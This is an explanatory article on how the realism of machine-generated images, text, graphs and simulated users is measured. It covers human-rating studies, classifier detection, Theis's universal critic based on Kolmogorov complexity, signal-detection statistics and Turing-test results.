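# Measuring the Realism of Machine-Generated Content

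## What it means to measure realism

The realism of machine-generated content is the degree to which an image, a text, a network or a simulated person's behaviour looks as if it came from the real process it imitates. Developers measure it to find out whether a new image or text generator is more realistic than the last one. Engineers who work on image compression measure it to check that a reconstructed picture still looks like a photograph, and companies that train AI assistants on simulated customers need those customers to behave much like real ones. Some measurements are people's judgements of the content, and others are scores that a computer calculates instead. The two often disagree.

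Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, encountered such a disagreement when studying technical support chats. They trained several small language models, programs that continue a text word by word, on 87,677 real chats between a telecommunications company's customers and support staff. The models then generated whole new chats, writing both the customer's and the assistant's messages. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a larger commercial model from OpenAI, write chats from instructions alone.

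Sixteen volunteers from the company read pairs of chats, without knowing whether either was real, and chose the one that seemed more authentic. The researchers turned the 333 votes into Elo ratings, the scale that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. They also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell each model's chats from real ones. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on an even mix of the two. They also calculated a diversity statistic, which is the number of different word sequences in the chats divided by the total number.

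| Who wrote the chats | Volunteers' realism rating (Elo) | Classifier accuracy | Diversity statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers and staff | 1111 | – | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 1103 | 97.7% | 0.65 |
| Llama 1B Instruct | 992 | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 270M | 947 | 98.6% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 845 | 100% | 0.63 |

The volunteers could hardly tell the Qwen chats from real ones. When the researchers resampled the votes 1,000 times to see how much the ranking depended on chance, Qwen ranked above the real chats in 41% of the samples. The classifier, however, separated the Qwen chats from real ones almost without error. The diversity statistic, like the volunteers' votes, placed Qwen close to the real chats, but it placed GPT-4o-mini nearly as close, even though the volunteers found GPT-4o-mini the least realistic of all.

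Veyret and colleagues suggest that the generated chats may each seem plausible while the collection is not statistically representative of real ones. A volunteer looking at two chats can't notice that some turn of phrase comes up too often across thousands of them. The researchers also allow that the classifier may depend on features unrelated to realism, and that the volunteers, not all of whom were experts in technical support, may have overlooked troubleshooting steps that no real customer would go through.

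People and automatic detectors disagreed about realism before today's chatbots existed. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) used text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and varied how the model chose each next word. When the model could pick only from the 40 likeliest words, students who had first worked through ten examples told its text from human writing 64% of the time, and a trained classifier did so 88% of the time. When it could pick any word, the students improved to 71% and the classifier fell to 79%. The restriction removes odd word choices that people notice, but it also produces an excess of common words, which a classifier detects easily. A simple threshold on the text's total probability was between 61% and 65% accurate throughout.

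### A definition, and the terms it needs

Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, calls an item realistic if it appears to have come from a particular process. Theis gives the example of a small grey "7" from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, which is realistic as a handwritten digit but quite unrealistic as a photograph of the natural world. An image's realism can therefore be judged only relative to a specified process.

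In mathematical terms, Theis asks whether the item is a plausible sample of a distribution. A distribution describes everything that a process can produce and how often it produces each thing. For a fair die, each of the six faces has a one in six chance. The photographs that people take also have a distribution, in which pets are common and volcanoes are rare, but nobody can write it down. A sample is one item that the process produces, such as one throw of the die or one photograph.

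A generative model is a program that learns from many real samples to approximate the distribution they come from, and can then produce new ones. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step, so two runs from the same opening usually give different texts. Researchers want to know how close the model's distribution is to the real one. They can't access the real distribution directly, so they use a finite collection of real items in its place.

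To compare items, a computer first turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding if a neural network produces it. A good embedding gives similar items similar numbers, so "the router is dead" and "my internet box won't start" end up close together although they share no words. A metric is any score calculated from such data to stand for realism. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a metric called MAUVE, which sorts the embeddings of human and generated utterances into clusters and compares how the two groups are spread over them. A cluster that contains many human utterances but no generated ones suggests that the model misses something. A score near 1 means that the two groups are practically indistinguishable. On three collections of conversations, language models scored 0.95 to 0.97 after their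 initial training on large bodies of text, but well below that after further training as helpful assistants.

A metric based on embeddings cannot detect differences that the embeddings don't capture. Kang and colleagues warn that embeddings built to capture meaning tend to ignore the emotional and cultural aspects of an utterance, which are a large part of what makes it sound human.

### Three choices behind every measurement

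Measuring realism requires choosing what to compare the content with, who or what judges it, and whether to judge one item or a whole set. Researchers do not always report these choices with their results, although each one can change the outcome.

The reference distribution is the real data that generated content is compared with, and the result can depend heavily on where those data come from. Ippolito and colleagues drew their human-written texts from the same kind of web pages as GPT-2's training material, so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising genre. An earlier team had used children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles as the human texts, and reported a score of 0.87 for a simple detection method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With matched web text, Ippolito and colleagues got 0.52 to 0.56 from the same method, and attributed the difference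 to the choice of human text. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine language models write replies to social media posts. A classifier was consistently worse at separating the generated replies from real ones on X than on Bluesky or Reddit.

The observer who judges realism may be a lay person, an expert, a trained classifier or another language model. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), *Can Humans Tell?*, 1,054 participants could not reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited five people who often use language models for writing, and their majority vote misjudged only one article in 300. Language models have their own bias as judges. When Veyret and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini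 grade chats for coherence, it gave the customer's part 4.98 out of 5 in chats it had written and 4.52 in real ones. Theis defines realism through an idealised observer, which avoids the question of which observer to trust, and hopes that human perception will agree because people face a similar task.

Judging the realism of one item, such as a picture or a chat, means deciding whether it could have come from the real process. Theis shows that probability is not a reliable score for this, because the most probable item can be thoroughly unrealistic. For a set of generated items, the question is whether, taken together, they are distributed like the real ones. Researchers measure this with a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are the same and positive when they differ. *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that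 no observer can tell a generated item from a real one if the divergence is small enough.

*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) argues for returning to the outputs themselves, using a "critic", a function that scores how untypical each output is. The critic can also score outputs in batches, so judging single items and judging whole sets differ only in batch size. A large enough batch in effect reveals the whole distribution behind the outputs, and requiring a good score then becomes equivalent to requiring a small divergence.

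### Realism, quality, truth, preference and diversity

Realism is distinct from quality. A painting of a dragon over a city can be sharp, well lit and free of any flaw, yet nobody will take it for a photograph, while a blurred holiday snapshot looks entirely real. *RAISE* (2025), a dataset of images for studying perceived realness, separates the two because camera pictures often contain distortions that lower their technical quality without making them look less real. As Theis notes, some researchers write "perceptual quality" for what others call realism, so a reader has to check which of the two a given score measures.

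Realism is also different from truth. "Water boils at one hundred degrees Celsius at a pressure of one standard atmosphere" is true, but it is hard to believe as a text message from a friend who is making tea. Errors can even be part of realism, since a simulated pupil who solves every exercise is a bad imitation of a real one. Kang and colleagues point out that language models find it difficult to "unknow" what they know, and so to reproduce real people's knowledge gaps and wrong methods.

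People may also like content that is plainly artificial. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of fifty well-known authors' styles by trained writers and AI models. When the models worked from instructions and examples, 516 general readers preferred their excerpts for writing quality, though a detection program recognised 97% of these excerpts as machine-written. Readers with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the detector flagged only 3% of its excerpts and both groups preferred them, so preference and realism can also rise together. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), even experts, who identified the origin of texts correctly 87.6% of the time, preferred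 the human text in only about half of the comparisons.

Researchers use "fidelity" for whether single items look real and "diversity" for whether the set covers the variety of the real data. A face generator that returns the same flawless portrait every time will convince anyone who sees one output but no one who sees ten. Kang and colleagues use this distinction to dispute a well-known claim that language models have passed the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a person. In one of the experiments behind that claim, judges took a model for the human 70% of the time. Judges who could not tell the difference would have done so 50% of the time, so these judges were telling the two apart but mislabeling them. A model built only to win such comparisons should always give the single most human-like reply, which real people do not do.

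Diversity alone does not make a set realistic either. When Veyret and colleagues paired the Qwen customer with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, the generated chats had a diversity statistic of 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 of real chats, but the classifier still identified the generated chats perfectly.

### Why graphs, text and behaviour are harder than pictures

Metrics for images can be wrong too, but people can catch the mistake by looking. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) gives examples from programs that add bad weather to existing images. Some of the altered images had only a bluish tint, with no rain or wet surfaces, yet were statistically closer to real photographs of rain than others with convincing streaks and reflections.

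A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines between some of them, called edges. It can represent the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the friendships in a school. O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, note that it is often impossible to judge generated graphs by looking at drawings of them. Graphs also can't be compared point by point, as images can be pixel by pixel, because their nodes have no particular order and two graphs rarely have the same size. Another approach is to count the fewest changes that turn one graph into the other, but an exact count takes too long to compute for large graphs. Researchers therefore summarise each graph by a descriptor, a list of numbers chosen by hand, such as how many nodes have one connection, how many have two, and so on. Every descriptor loses some information. For example, one popular descriptor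 records how far the neighbours of each node are connected to each other, and it gives the same result for a single group in which everyone knows everyone as for several such groups with no contact between them.

People can read generated text, but reading items one at a time tells them little about the collection. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) describes generated social media posts that are plausible individually but share linguistic patterns that set them apart from real ones. Pagan and colleagues call human judgement a low bar for this reason. When each of nine models worked from a description of the user it was imitating, their classifier recognised every model's replies with at least 85% accuracy. The best attempts to make the replies more human-like lowered that accuracy only to between 70% and 80%. When the researchers selected the replies that were hardest to detect, the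 replies also moved further in meaning from what the real user had written.

Behaviour also unfolds over time and in response to others. What a simulated customer says affects what the assistant does next, so a small bias, such as a little too much patience, can change how the exchange ends. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw pairs of sessions with a coding assistant, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and picked the simulated one as real in 46% of 312 judgements, which is statistically no different from guessing. This shows that the simulated sessions look realistic, but not whether an assistant would perform equally well with both kinds of user.

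Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, examined that question for other simulators, using a test in which an AI agent carries out tasks for a user. They kept the agent the same and changed only the user. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with users played by leading commercial models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) offers a likely reason. It compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants and found that the simulated users cooperated too readily, were too similar to each other, and showed little of the frustration and vagueness of real users. Models not trained to play users can also make the agent less successful than it is with real people, and two of them lowered its success by about 15 percentage points in the *MIMESIS* tests. Simulators trained specifically to imitate users came closest,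 within 10.3 points of the human result.

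## Why a probable item need not be a realistic one

Theis argues that realism can't be scored by calculating how probable an item is under the real process, even by someone who knows that process exactly. Many programs that search data for outliers use this method, because an item that the process hardly ever produces looks suspicious. Theis uses coin flips to show why it fails.

### Probability, typicality and feature tests

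Suppose a program simulates a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. In 100 flips we expect about 51 heads, and we would suspect a bug if the program printed nothing but heads. Yet 100 heads is the most probable sequence, since changing any tail into a head raises the probability a little. It is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads and 49 tails. Mixed results are still far more common because about 10²⁹ sequences contain 51 heads and only one contains 100, a difference that the probability of a single sequence doesn't reflect.

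The same thing happens with images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) studied diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. When they changed the procedure to look for the pictures to which the model gives the highest probability, they got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry photographs, depending on the settings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their probability, and stronger blurring raised it more. Pictures with less detail were more probable, and the probabilities followed the size of the compressed image file with a correlation of 97%.

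For continuous quantities, how realistic a value appears from its probability density also depends on the scale of measurement. Theis describes a distribution in which values near zero have the highest density and so appear the most realistic. After a change of scale, the same data have equal density everywhere.

A common fix is to check whether an item's probability is normal for the process, rather than whether it is high. An item's surprise, measured in bits, is −log₂ of its probability, so an outcome with a one in eight chance has 3 bits of surprise. A process's entropy is the average surprise of its outcomes. Long sequences almost always have a surprise close to the entropy, and information theorists call such sequences typical. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy of 100 flips is about 47 bits. A run of 100 heads has only about 15 bits of surprise, so the test correctly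 rejects it.

Every sequence of 100 fair coin flips has the same probability, and therefore the same 100 bits of surprise, so all of them are typical, including 100 tails. Theis gives a second example, in which the real process produces images of random noise. A program that adjusted some other picture until it was typical of this process would change only the picture's contrast, and the objects in it would remain. A typical item may therefore still be unrealistic, although an item that is not typical is suspect.

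Typicality can still be useful for detection. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) trained a model on real images only and compared the number of bits it needed to encode a picture with the number it should have needed on average. The two numbers were close for real images but differed significantly for synthetic ones.

Another option is to test particular features. Counting heads would expose a sequence of 100 tails but miss one that strictly alternates between heads and tails, so a tester might add a feature for alternation, then one for repeated groups of three, and so on. But being one exact sequence is also a feature, and a fair coin has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of producing any given sequence. A tester who allowed every feature would therefore reject every sequence, including those from a real coin.

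### The universal critic

Theis traces the failures of probability and typicality to the same mistake. Both describe an item on the assumption that it came from the real process, when the observer wants to find out whether it did. The alternative that Theis proposes comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what makes a sequence random. Mathematicians there had put forward several definitions of randomness, and the ones that survived scrutiny turned out to be equivalent. For realism they lead to a score that Theis calls the universal critic:

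U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of item x under the real process. The first term is therefore the item's surprise, which is also the length of its description in the most efficient code for that process. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. The score is therefore how many bits shorter this program is than the description in the code for the real process. A high score means that the item has some regularity that the real process does not account for, and so looks unrealistic.

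The table works this out for 100 flips of a fair coin. The program lengths are rough figures for a compact programming language.

| Sequence | Surprise, −log₂ P | Shortest program, K | Score, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tails | 100 bits | about 20 bits | about 80 |
| Strict alternation of heads and tails | 100 bits | about 25 bits | about 75 |
| Irregular flips | 100 bits | slightly over 100 bits | about 0 or just below |

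A program for 100 tails only needs an instruction to print "tails" 100 times. An irregular sequence follows no rule, so its program has to list every flip. Few sequences have short programs, so a real coin almost never produces one with a high score. The chance that the real process produces an item with a score of 80 or more is at most 2⁻⁸⁰, which is less than one in 10²⁴.

The value of K depends on the programming language. In Python, for example, print('T'*100) takes 14 characters, or 112 bits, which is more than the 100 bits needed to record the flips directly. The values of K in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount matters a great deal for 100 flips and hardly at all for a million, so the critic is imprecise for short items.

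The formula also answers the question of how probable the real process is, given the item. Imagine a list of every process that a computer could simulate, from "always tails" to a program that draws landscapes. Each process has a weight, which is the probability we give it before seeing the item, and simpler processes have larger weights. Let S(x) be the weighted average of the probabilities that all these processes give to x. Apart from a constant, K(x) equals −log S(x), and so

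−U(x) = log P(x) − log S(x)

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, turns the right-hand side into the log-probability of the real process after seeing x, minus its log-probability before. A high U therefore means that seeing the item makes the real process less credible. If "always tails" starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, it is still at least 2⁸⁰ times as credible as a fair coin after 100 tails in a row.

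These weights also solve the problem with features. A process that always prints one particular irregular sequence would explain that sequence perfectly, but it takes about 100 bits to describe, so its weight is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels the advantage of the perfect fit. A rule counts against an item only if describing the rule takes far fewer bits than the item's surprise.

Theis also justifies the formula as a statistical test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two explanations of the data compares the data's probability under each. The critic compares the real process with all computable alternatives at once. Its score is lower than that of a test against any single alternative by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of that alternative's description.

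*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, by Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, gives an example of a regularity that simpler tests miss. The longest run of heads in n fair coin flips is usually close to log₂ n, which is six or seven for 100 flips. People who invent "random" sequences make their runs too short. A program that cut off every run too early could still produce every short pattern about as often as a real coin does, but the length of its longest run would reveal the difference. The paper also shows that the formula needs a correction to cover items of every length, though the correction may be irrelevant for items of one fixed size.

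### Judging one item or a whole batch

A single item often provides too little evidence to judge realism. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests how well language models produce random values by comparing many answers to the same request with the correct distribution. Some models kept giving nearly the same reasonable answer.

For such cases Theis defines a batched critic, which scores several items together on the assumption that one unknown process made them all. The evidence grows with every item, but the length of the process's description is subtracted only once. Suppose a generator takes 1,000 bits to describe and each of its images provides, on average, 10 bits of evidence against it. One image is then not enough to guarantee detection. A batch of 1,000 images provides 10,000 bits, which leaves at least 9 bits per image after subtracting the description. The description matters less as the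 batch grows, so the average score approaches a divergence.

Theis argues that the batched critic resembles a human rater more closely than other measures do. In a typical study, raters see a stream of images and remember the earlier ones. A metric that scores one image at a time gives the hundredth copy of a picture the same score as the first. A divergence corresponds to an observer who has already seen infinitely many examples. Theis places an ideal observer between these extremes, one who knows the real process from experience but has to learn about the generator. This observer scores each image according to current beliefs about the generator, then updates those beliefs. The observer's scores add up to exactly the batched critic's score. This equality is mathematical, and Theis offers no experiment showing that real raters learn this way.

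Describing a generator that has merely memorised its training photographs means describing every photograph in its collection, which takes so many bits that a single output gets a low score. Theis accepts this result, because a person shown one of the photographs couldn't tell it from a new one either. But the score jumps when a photograph comes up twice in a batch, because the real process would have to produce the same picture again by chance, whereas a short program can just copy it. With 50,000 memorised photographs, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 260 outputs.

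Batch size also helps explain a puzzle in image compression. Theory predicts that if a decoder's outputs must have the same distribution as real images, the sender and receiver need to share random numbers that take up much more space than the compressed file. But Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, know of no neural codec that has reported such a need. With Wagner, they had already proved that if the outputs need only satisfy every computable critic, the shared random numbers don't help unless the batch grows exponentially with the size of the item, and nobody inspects that many images at once. Their main proofs concern sequences of independent symbols, which are much simpler than photographs.

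### From the formula to a usable score

No program can calculate K for every item. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell which of those will ever finish running. This does not affect the proof by Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, which only requires that the critic exist. A codec that satisfies the strictest possible critic also satisfies any weaker one, such as a human viewer. Scoring an actual picture, however, requires a computable substitute for K.

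The usual substitute for K is the item's size after lossless compression, for instance as a PNG file. A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that outputs the item, so the file's size is at least K, up to a constant. A score that uses this size in place of K will therefore tend to be too low, and it will miss any regularity that the compressor cannot exploit. *Information Content and Entropy of Finite Patterns from a Combinatorial Perspective* (2025) gives the example of a pattern built from the Fibonacci sequence, which a short rule generates in full but which appeared random when measured with gzip.

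Different compressors also give different sizes, though this matters less when comparing whole collections of images. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) ranked datasets by how far they could be compressed, and the rankings from five compression methods agreed closely, with correlations of roughly 0.80 to 0.95. But this agreement does not show that any of the compressors comes close to K. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a compressor doesn't identify the program that produced the data.

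Even so, this rough substitute repaired a well-known failure, in which generative models trained on one set of images gave higher probabilities to images from a quite different set. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) suspected that the models were responding to simplicity. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single flat colour. The probability rose as the images became simpler, although the models had not been trained on such images. Serrà and colleagues then subtracted each image's compressed size from its surprise, which gives the universal critic with a compressor in place of K.

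The table shows how well the two scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones for two models, Glow and PixelCNN++, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means the score consistently rates the unfamiliar images as the more familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow: surprise alone | Glow: minus compressed size | PixelCNN++: surprise alone | PixelCNN++: minus compressed size |
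|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| Faces of celebrities | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Other small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Other small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

Theis cites this result as support for the universal critic. The improvement is large when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the training photographs, but small when they are ordinary photographs of other things. In one case, subtracting the compressed size made the score worse. Modern generators already produce images that resemble photographs, so a realism metric for them has to handle images much closer to the ordinary photographs than to the simpler images.

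Better substitutes for K may help. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) tests whether language models can write short programs that output given data, a task closer to the definition of K than compressing a file. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) describes a version of K for text, proposed by Cosma, that measures the length of the shortest prompt that makes a fixed language model produce the text. Under this measure, a stock phrase would be simple because the model has learned it, even if no short rule generates its letters.

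Theis sees another approximation in a technique for making three-dimensional models from written descriptions. The technique uses an image generator as a guide, raising an image's probability given the description while lowering its probability across all descriptions. The second part corresponds to S, the mixture of alternative explanations. Without it the scenes were blurry, and the developers got the best results by weighting it heavily. This evidence is indirect, but it comes from a harder task than detection, because a program that optimises its output against a score will find whatever weaknesses the score has. Theis leaves open how to build a critic that withstands such optimisation.

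The formula also requires P, and Theis proposes using a good generative model for it. Any error in the model becomes an error in the score, and researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) recounts that some researchers blame the failures of probability on the difference between high density and typicality, others on inaccurate models, and others on details such as texture that different sets of images share. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that these methods, including the correction for compressed size, reduce everything a model has learned to one or a few numbers. Its alternative keeps the responses from every part of the model and compares whole batches.

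Even a perfect critic would not judge as people do. The binary digits of pi look random to anyone who doesn't recognise them, but a short program can print any number of them, so a long stretch would get a very high score. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz add that nobody could tell by eye whether a set of photographs was slightly easier to compress than natural ones. Passing the critic is therefore more than enough to convince a person, and developers who make content for human viewers may spend effort on differences that no viewer would see.

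People also object to things that the critic would accept. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) reports that people take long streaks as a sign that a sequence is not random, and prefer sequences that alternate more than real coin flips do. Psychologists model such judgements with a ratio like the critic's, which compares a sequence's probability under a random process with its probability under a non-random one. But they allow only a small family of non-random processes, chosen to resemble the patterns people notice. Theis suggests similarly limiting S to fewer alternatives when measuring realism, but does not try to work out which alternatives people consider.

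There is a little evidence that people respond to complexity itself. In an experiment in *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), the only participant judged whether each of 200 ten-digit strings seemed random. The higher a string's estimated K, the more likely he was to call it random. But this is one person's judgment, and strings of digits are very different from photographs.

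## Asking people whether something is real

The most direct way to measure realism is to show people real and generated items and ask them which are which. Researchers don't need a formula for the process that produces real items, because participants already know what photographs, news stories or conversations are like. But the score depends on how the researchers ask, how many answers they collect and who gives them.

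### Four kinds of test

In the simplest test, a participant sees one item at a time and answers "real" or "generated". Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people 20 photographs of faces and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a commercial image generator. Each face appeared for 2.75 seconds, and participants answered correctly 65.5% of the time.

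An accuracy figure like this depends on both people's ability to see a difference and their preference for one of the answers. Someone who calls everything real gets all the real items right and all the generated ones wrong. In *MiRAGeNews* (2024), three people judged each news picture with its caption, and the majority verdict was correct for 97% of the real news but only 45.8% of the generated news. A reader who saw only the average, about 71%, might conclude that people were fairly good at recognising both.

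Psychologists measure a participant's ability to tell real items from generated ones separately from their tendency to answer "real". R is the share of real items that the participant calls real, and G is the share of generated items that they call real. The participant's sensitivity, written d′, measures the ability and is z(R) − z(G), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the Firefly test R was about 74% and G about 43%, which gives a d′ of 0.64 − (−0.18) = 0.82. Someone who can't tell the difference has equal R and G, so their d′ is zero however often they answer "real". The criterion, −½[z(R) + z(G)], measures the tendency to answer "real". It was about −0.23 in the Firefly test, and the minus sign means that the participants leaned towards "real".

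A paired test removes this problem. Participants see a real and a generated item together and have to pick one, so a general tendency to trust what they see doesn't affect the score. They may still favour one position, such as the left, so researchers vary the order. Pairs are usually easier than single items because people can compare directly. When Wang and colleagues asked experts about machine-written text, one Russian annotator picked out the human news article in every pair, but accuracy on single academic summaries in Russian was only 80%. The material also differed, so the format probably explains only part of the gap.

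People rate how realistic an item is on a scale, often from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings into a mean opinion score. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, generated images averaged 3.58 and human-made images 4.22. A scale has no natural chance level, and even the human-made images fell well short of 5, so a generated item's score means little unless real items are rated too. People with a professional background in visual work gave higher ratings to both kinds of image, which makes scores from different groups of raters hard to compare.

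Finally, the participant can hold a live conversation, asking questions and reacting to the answers. This is the most demanding test for the machine and the most labour-intensive to run, since each judgement takes minutes and often requires a second person to talk to.

### What an accuracy score implies about the distance

For single items, accuracy is exactly related to a divergence called the total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all possible items, where P(x) is an item's probability under the real process and Q(x) is its probability under the generator. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no item in common.

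Suppose that each item is equally likely to come from either source. An ideal observer, who knows both distributions, names whichever source gives the item the higher probability. The chance that item x appears and the observer names its source correctly is then half the larger of P(x) and Q(x). The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half their difference, so adding up over all items gives

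best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance

Suppose the real process is a fair coin and the generator is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The probabilities differ by 0.2 for heads and 0.2 for tails, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 0.2. The observer's best rule is to answer "generated" for heads and "real" for tails. That is right for 70% of the generated flips and 50% of the real ones, or 60% overall, which matches the formula.

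No participant can do better than the ideal observer, so if people reach 60% accuracy, the distance must be at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 40% implies the same, because reversing every answer would give 60%. But an accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the distance is zero, because participants may have missed a difference that a better observer would find.

The formula assumes that each item is equally likely to be real or generated. If 98% of the items are generated, someone who always answers "generated" scores 98% without looking at them. The formula also does not apply to paired tests, in which participants see two items and can reach a higher accuracy at the same distance. An accuracy of 60% in a paired test guarantees only that the distance is at least about 0.11.

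### Error bars, attention and pay

Participants who guess will rarely get exactly half their answers right. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of answers. Near 50% accuracy, the margin is about 10 percentage points for 100 answers, 5 points for 400 and 1 point for 10,000. Distinguishing 52% accuracy from guessing therefore takes over 2,000 answers.

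Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes independent answers. Twenty answers from one sharp-eyed participant tend to be alike, and so do twenty people's answers about the same badly drawn face. A good test therefore needs many people and many items. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) calculated beforehand that they needed 60 people per group to have an 85% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between three groups.

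Small tests make it easy for a machine to pass. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had judges in Finland question a person and ChatGPT 5.2, and decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Excluding the undecided verdicts, the judges were right 52% of the time, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so their true accuracy could be two in three.

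As a safeguard, researchers can include a weak imitation that people ought to recognise. If people spot it, they were paying attention and the test can detect at least large differences. Researchers also plant trials with an obvious answer. Gray and colleagues occasionally showed a chair or a lamp instead of a face, and asked participants not to respond. In the untrained single-face test, they excluded 53 of 239 people for responding to three or more of the five objects.

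Studies rarely pay participants more for accurate answers. Ivory and colleagues paid every participant £5 for about half an hour, and Gray and colleagues paid the people they recruited online about £3 and their volunteers nothing. A flat fee gives people no extra reward for looking closely, so scores may understate how well they could do with more at stake.

Feedback changes what the test measures. Gray and colleagues gave a new group of participants about five minutes of training, which pointed out faults such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth and included ten practice faces with the correct answers. These participants did significantly better than untrained ones. Their scores measure how well people do when they have been told what to look for, which is useful for assessing professional image screeners but less useful for predicting what a casual viewer will notice. Accuracy can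 also change during a long session. In the news experiment by Loth and colleagues, it rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake".

### The Turing test

In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to appear human, and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 of these games, each lasting up to five minutes, for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The participants were psychology students at one university and paid workers recruited online, and they took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned.

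The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, included as a weak imitation. Some models received only an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with online workers and fifteen-minute conversations. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

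| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, plain instruction | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain instruction | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, plain instruction | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

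The instruction mattered as much as the model. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall with the persona and 36% without it. GPT-4o with the plain instruction did no better than ELIZA, which suggests that these models needed specific instructions to seem human.

A perfect imitation would win 50% of the time, because it would do as well as one randomly chosen person against another. By Kang and colleagues' argument, a machine that wins 73% of the time is distinguishable from people, and anyone who learned to reverse the judges' choices would be right in 73% of the games.

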